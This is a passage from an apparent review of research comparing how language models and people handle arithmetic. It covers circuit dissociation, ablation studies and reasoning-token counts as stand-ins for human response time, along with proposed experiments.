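*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examines whether language models separate arithmetic from language as brains seem to. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Its ten tasks included solving expressions in digits ("2 * 1 + 3"), solving the same expressions in words, writing an expression out in words without solving it, and choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun.

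For each task, they found the 2.5% of connections between the model's parts that mattered most. To test a circuit, they left these connections alone and gave all the others the activity they had on a different problem of the same kind. They then computed a faithfulness score like that of Nikankin and colleagues, but used the model's result on the other problem as the baseline. A score of 1 means that the circuit keeps all of the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 that it keeps none. They also tested each circuit on the other tasks. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

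| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Writing out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words could replace each other almost completely, so notation matters little when this model calculates. Neither circuit worked for choosing between "is" and "are". Circuits in the other models also grouped mostly by task, though the groupings were only moderately similar across models.

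The separation is less clean than it appears in the bottom-right corner of the table. The circuit for writing out an expression recovered 0.48 on sums, 80% of what the sum circuit recovered, although writing out an expression requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues think the 2.5% limit left unnecessary connections in this circuit, and the overlap shrank when they used the smallest circuit that still worked. In Qwen3-1.7B, a circuit for finding the main word of a phrase recovered 0.47 on sums written in digits, compared with 0.61 for the sum circuit.

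Another task asked which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. The sum circuit of Qwen3-8B scored 0.36 on this task, and the circuit for this task scored 0.24 on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not work through an expression in order, as a person would. But the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" scored 0.31 on the same task, so a score of about 0.3 is weak evidence for this. The main experiments counted only the first token of the answer, and the grammar circuits' scores dropped when the researchers counted the whole answer.

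The same team had earlier compared internal states instead of circuits. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025), they trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary text from arithmetic in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Gemma, it separated the two perfectly from the first layer onwards, even when the arithmetic was written in words. But it classified every school word problem as language, and the researchers suggested that models have a separate arithmetic region for each format.

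Later evidence counts against that suggestion. Naganna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B uses many of the same neurons for expressions and word problems, and the word-problem circuit of Qwen3-8B scored 0.60 on plain sums, the same as the sum circuit. The model solved only 37% of the word problems, though, so that circuit may not represent successful reasoning. The classifier also perfectly separated equations in digits from equations in words, although both need the same calculation. A model's internal states can differ between two texts even when it uses the same neurons to reach an answer.

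### Units that respond to hard sums

Neuroscientists often find a brain area with a functional localizer, which compares brain activity in two conditions, such as hard and easy sums, to find places that respond more to one of them. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this method to 11 language models and five models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

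One study compared each model's activity on hard and easy additions and subtractions, and selected the 1% of units that ranked highest in this comparison. It then set these units to zero and gave the model multiple-choice mathematics questions. For comparison, it also removed a random 1% and the lowest-ranked 1%. It repeated the procedure with stories that require the reader to work out what someone else believes.

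The method found no units specific to mathematics. Removing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did on any test. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, removing the bottom units did the most damage. Units selected with sums also mattered more for the stories about beliefs than units selected with such stories did.

One reason may be that Jamaa and colleagues removed values from the residual stream, where each value may carry information for many tasks. If the bottom units included strongly negative values, setting them to zero would also change the model a great deal. The localizer also compared only hard sums with easy ones, which differ in length and effort as well as in mathematics, while the test questions covered algebra, geometry and statistics. The result is good evidence against this version of the localizer, but it doesn't show that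 models have no units specialized for arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found 28 such neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B by tracing a calculation.

### One operation without another

The equivalent of BRI and LEC in a language model would be two ablations, one that damages multiplication much more than subtraction and one that does the reverse. None of the studies above ran this test. Kisako and colleagues mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication in the same problems, and Jamaa and colleagues did not score the operations separately. Nikankin and colleagues identified neurons for each operation. So did Naganna and colleagues, but they did not check whether the neurons for one operation also contribute to the others.

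Lindsey and colleagues came closer to separating exact from approximate answers. When they disrupted the route Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to find the last digit of 36+59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the size was roughly right. BRI's five wrong answers to simple sums were also close, each off by one. To complete a double dissociation, another intervention would have to leave the last digit right but make the size wrong, producing an answer such as 65 or 125.

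Researchers could test whether multiplication and subtraction can be impaired separately in Llama 3 8B by ranking its neurons for each operation, then removing equal numbers of neurons that matter for only one. The problems should be equally hard for the model before the ablation, since Llama is better at subtraction. To test approximation, researchers could use Lemer and colleagues' task of choosing between two wrong sums. A model could pass this test by calculating the exact sum, as LEC did, but it would not show the slower responses that made this detectable in LEC.

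### How far the analogy holds

Researchers choose which units to remove from a model, while a stroke damages whatever tissue a blood vessel supplies. All three men in Varley and colleagues' study had damage throughout the territory of the left middle cerebral artery, which includes language areas and part of the parietal lobe. Two abilities can therefore be lost together just because the tissue they depend on shares a blood supply. Similarly, acalculia and confusion about fingers may occur together in Gerstmann's syndrome more because the cortical areas involved are close together than because of how people calculate. Lesions are also rarely confined to the area of interest. LEC had further damage in the white matter and scored poorly on general tests of cognition.

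Ablation avoids these problems, but researchers bias the test if they choose neurons because they favour the right answer, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Patient studies have a similar bias, because researchers select patients for their deficits. Ablating random neurons, or testing every stroke patient who arrives at a clinic, gives a fairer baseline.

Researchers know the model's accuracy before the ablation, and they can restore the removed units and remove others instead. They can also test the damaged model immediately, while patients have often had years to recover or find another method. P.R., for example, counted up from one to name a quantity, and LEC replaced estimation with exact sums. Without further training, a model can't learn a new method like these, though its remaining units may still produce the answer in another way.

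Setting units to zero can also damage a model in general, since the later layers may never receive a zero from those units in normal use. Replacing activity with its average is milder, but a loss of accuracy on sums still means little unless the model does other tasks as well as before. Neurologists test patients' memory, naming and drawing for the same reason. As a control, Feucht and colleagues switched off all the other neurons in the same MLP, which hurt addition far less than switching off their 28. To show that the 28 matter only for arithmetic, researchers would also have to test the damaged model on tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are".

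## Stand-ins for response time

Psychologists discovered the problem-size, distance and carry effects largely by timing people. Timing a language model does not reveal such effects. Llama 3 8B does the same amount of computation for "2+3=" and "47+38=". A model that reads each digit as a separate token takes longer on 47+38, but only because it has more tokens to process. It takes the same time on 21+48 and 27+48, although the carry in 27+48 slows people down. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to measure how hard a problem is for a model.

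### The probability of the answer

The easiest substitute to obtain is the probability that the model gives the right answer. If the model writes 85 as two digits, this is

P(85) = P(8) × P(5 after 8)

For questions with two possible answers, Shaki and colleagues calculated a confidence score by dividing the model's probability for the right answer by its total probability for both answers. They compared this score to a person's error rate, which usually rises with response time.

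Capable models give the right answer to most simple sums a probability close to 1, which hides any differences between sums. Shaki and colleagues made some of their tasks harder, for example by putting up to 15 spaces between the letters of a word that GPT-3 had to recognize. Differences then appeared, but they may partly reflect how well GPT-3 reads spaced letters. Researchers can also use the log odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spread out probabilities close to 1.

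A common theory of quick decisions explains how log odds could stand in for time. On this theory, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers. If the threshold is the same for every problem, the average decision time is proportional to

tanh(L/2) / L

where L is the log odds of a right answer. Log odds of 4 and 8 correspond to 98.2% and 99.97% accuracy, which are hard to tell apart in an experiment, but the decision takes about twice as long at 4. Applying this to a model means assuming that its probabilities work like a person's error rates. There is some support for this from outside arithmetic. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which models gave their top answer a larger lead on problems that people solved faster.

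A model's confidence also depends on things that have little to do with difficulty. GPT-3 became more confident when Shaki and colleagues added the word "hundred" to both numbers, although 100 and 200 have the same ratio as 1 and 2. They asked about each of 36 pairs of digits in 120 wordings, and their statistical test apparently treated all 4,320 answers as independent. Rewording a question doesn't add participants, so the result looks more certain than 36 pairs can justify.

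### The layer where the answer appears

Researchers can also measure how deep in the model the answer becomes readable. They train a probe at every layer, or apply the model's final scoring step there, and record the earliest layer from which the right answer ranks first and stays first. If that were layer 30 for 21+48 and layer 34 for 27+48, the model would show something like a carry effect. In GPT-NeoX-20B, Baeumel and colleagues found that the right answer reached first place at an earlier layer for small sums than for large ones, which looks like a problem-size effect.

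This measure relies on each layer being like a moment of a person's time. But people can answer as soon as they have finished, while a model has to run all its layers. Ordinary training doesn't reward it for having the answer early, so a late answer may not mean a hard problem. The measure is also coarse, since a model with 32 layers can give at most 32 different values, and most sums may fall within a few of them.

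The result also depends on the tool, because the final scoring step can detect the answer too late and a flexible probe can detect it too early. If the model gets a problem wrong, the right answer may never rank first, so the hardest problems may have no measurement.

### Similarity between internal states

Shah and colleagues took more similar internal states as a sign of slower comparison. For two states u and v, the cosine measure they used is

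similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This suits comparison, where the task is to tell two numbers apart, but it does not carry over easily to addition. The operands in 6+6 are identical, so it should be among the slowest sums, yet people are unusually fast at ties.

For arithmetic, comparing whole problems makes more sense. A researcher could record the model's state at the equals sign for 7 × 8 and measure how similar it is to the states for 6 × 8 and 7 × 9. If interference from neighbouring products slows people down, they should take longer on problems whose states are more similar to those of neighbouring problems. However, numbers that look alike on the page also have similar states, and later layers can separate similar states, so high similarity does not mean that the problem is hard for the model.

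### Reasoning tokens in visual search

The closest counterpart to response time is the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers, because the model can spend more computation on one problem than on another. Using this count as a stand-in assumes that every token represents about the same amount of work. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, call the measure coarse and suggest that computation per token may be a better one.

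In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) tested the measure on visual search, where psychologists time people as they look for an object among others. People spot a red T among black Ts at once, however many black Ts there are. They take longer to find a red T among red Ls and black Ts as the number of letters grows. Wick showed models displays of 4 to 32 letters, asked whether there was a red T, and compared the models' token counts with 75,910 human trials from an earlier study.

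The models' token counts stayed flat when colour alone was enough to find the target. In the harder search, when the red T was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about 5 more tokens for each additional letter, and people took about 9 milliseconds longer. Wick averaged the results for each of the 16 combinations of search type, display size and target presence. Across these averages, the correlation between tokens and human times was 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and 0.63 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking. The correlations for o4-mini (0.37) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.21) were not statistically significant.

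Each added letter slows people about 2.8 times as much when there is no red T, because they have to rule out more of the letters. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, writing about 5 tokens per letter when the red T was present and 3 when it was absent. Wick suggests that the models may write more to confirm a target they have found. But when GPT-5.5 searched for a black T among black Ls, it wrote 12.5 tokens per letter without a target and 3.8 with one, which matches the direction seen in people, so the reversal seems to depend on the display.

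In an enumeration test, the two strongest models counted one to four black Ts among up to 32 letters. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. Token counts rose with the number of Ts and the number of letters, and GPT-5.5 wrote more than a thousand tokens on the most crowded displays. Wick contrasts these results with people, who lose accuracy above four items, but no display had more than four Ts and no people took this test. The test is also weak evidence about subitizing, because a T is hard to tell from an L made of the same two strokes.

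Results from Claude Opus 4.8 also show that token counts can understate a task's difficulty. The model adjusts how much it reasons, and on many of these tasks it wrote only three to five tokens. Asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones, it used few tokens but was right in only 51 of the 100 trials without one.

### Correlations within and between tasks

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) is the main study comparing the length of models' reasoning with human response time. It covered seven tasks, including arithmetic in digits and in words. In its method, which most later studies follow, researchers take the logarithms of the number of reasoning tokens and the average human response time for each problem, and correlate the two. A correlation within a task tests whether the problems that take people longer also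 get more tokens. A correlation between tasks uses only each task's averages.

A strong correlation between tasks says nothing about the problems within them, as these invented figures show:

| Problem | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 21+48 | 2 seconds | 60 tokens |
| 27+48 | 3 seconds | 50 tokens |
| Easy logic problem | 20 seconds | 700 tokens |
| Hard logic problem | 30 seconds | 600 tokens |

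People take longer on logic than on arithmetic, and the model writes more on logic too, so the averages agree. But within each task, the model writes more on the problem that people find easier. Conversely, a model's output lengths can rank the sums in the same order as people's response times but be far too long on all of them.

The published correlations are:

| Study | Models | Within tasks | Between tasks |
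|---|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 to 0.89, average 0.57 | 0.97 (seven tasks) |
| Hu and Wang | GPT-OSS-20B and 120B | 0.24 to 0.91 | About 0.89 (six tasks) |
| Arthur | Seven reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 (choosing explanations) | None |
| Wang | Five reasoning models | 0.16 to 0.30 (visual puzzles) | None |

The correlations between tasks are higher but are based on only six or seven points. In Hu and Wang's data, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and intuitive judgements about short stories took the most. Text length may explain part of this pattern. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that problem length alone correlated with response time at 0.67, and therefore controlled for length before comparing people with models, which Hu and Wang did not do.

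People and models can treat the same problem differently even when the correlation within a task is good. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. For the models, failed attempts were longer than successful ones. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this result compares different models rather than repeated attempts by one. Wang left out arithmetic because the reasoning models made almost no errors on it.

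### Longer reasoning on harder sums

Hu and Wang looked more closely at arithmetic, with 168 problems that 60 people had also solved. They checked whether the two models wrote more tokens for subtraction than for addition, for problems with a carry than for those without, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers. They made these four comparisons for each model, with problems in digits and in words, at three settings of reasoning effort. The models wrote more tokens for the harder problems in 47 of the 48 comparisons.

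This count overstates the evidence. The effort setting hardly changed the number of tokens on arithmetic, so the 48 cases are close to 16 cases measured three times. Problems with more or longer numbers also take more tokens to copy out. Carrying is a better test, since 27+48 needs a carry and 21+48 doesn't, but both are equally long. People took significantly longer on problems with carries when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B wrote significantly more tokens for carries in digits at every effort setting, but the effect for the two models combined fell just short of significance.

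People may slow down on additions with a carry because they have to hold the 1 in working memory. A model that writes out column addition would produce more tokens on these problems because it has to write an extra step, such as "carry the 1", even if that step were easy for it. Both would then show a carry effect, but for different reasons. Similarly, a model might write longer reasoning for large products just because it checks them more often, which may not be why people are slow on 7 × 8.

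Marin Dujmović objected to the study by de Varda and colleagues, arguing that similar behaviour is no evidence of a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim only that effort varies with the problem in the same way, not that the steps are the same. Exceptions to an effect are more informative than its general trend, because fewer explanations predict them. Many systems would use more effort on problems with larger products, but only some would also use less on ties and multiples of 5, as people do.

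### Training and settings

The number of tokens a model writes also depends on how developers trained it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the imitators, although they also wrote long reasoning. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports a test of ten models. Most wrote more on harder tasks, but the smallest, also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, wrote more on easier language tasks.

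Models also write text that they may not need. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1 often checks a correct answer several times. This matters little for a correlation unless the model checks some kinds of problem more than others. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely reduced performance.

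The correlation with human times also depends on how researchers run the model. Arthur first had each model always choose its most probable next token, then let three models choose more randomly and averaged 10 to 25 runs per problem. The correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, but the small rise for DeepSeek-R1 was not significant. The human times were averages over about 30 people, so a single run per problem puts the model at a disadvantage.

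Hu and Wang conclude that the match with people does not depend on the effort setting. They acknowledge that such a result would be uninformative if the setting did not change the length of the reasoning, as happened with arithmetic.

### The same problems and the same measures

A better comparison would give people and models the same problems and measure both in the same way. The problems could include the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and pairs of sums with the same answer, such as 27+48 and 23+52, where only the first needs a carry. The comparison would use open models that tokenize numbers differently, such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B.

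People and language models both make errors, so researchers could compare them on that measure. People would answer each problem under a deadline short enough to make them wrong about 8% of the time, and the researchers would record how many gave each answer. The models would answer in one pass. To keep a model from getting nearly every problem right, the researchers would raise its temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities, until its overall error rate was also 8%. They could then check whether people and models make the most errors on the same problems and give the same wrong answers most often.

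In a second part, people would have unlimited time, and reasoning models would solve each problem 25 times, writing out their steps. The researchers would correlate human times with the models' token counts separately for sums and products, using only correct answers and controlling for problem and answer length. They would also check how well the times of half the people predict those of the other half, because no model can be expected to predict human times much better than that.

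To find out whether an effect has the same cause in people and models, researchers have to vary that cause. To test whether practice causes the problem-size effect in both, they could invent an operation whose answers are arbitrary and so can't be calculated, then teach it to people over several days and to a model through extra training. Half of the people and one copy of the model would practise problems with small numbers ten times as often as problems with large numbers, and the other half and a second copy would do the reverse. If practice causes the effect, it should reverse in the groups that practised large numbers more. If it reversed in people but not in the model, the model's problem-size effect would need another explanation, such as the way it represents large numbers.
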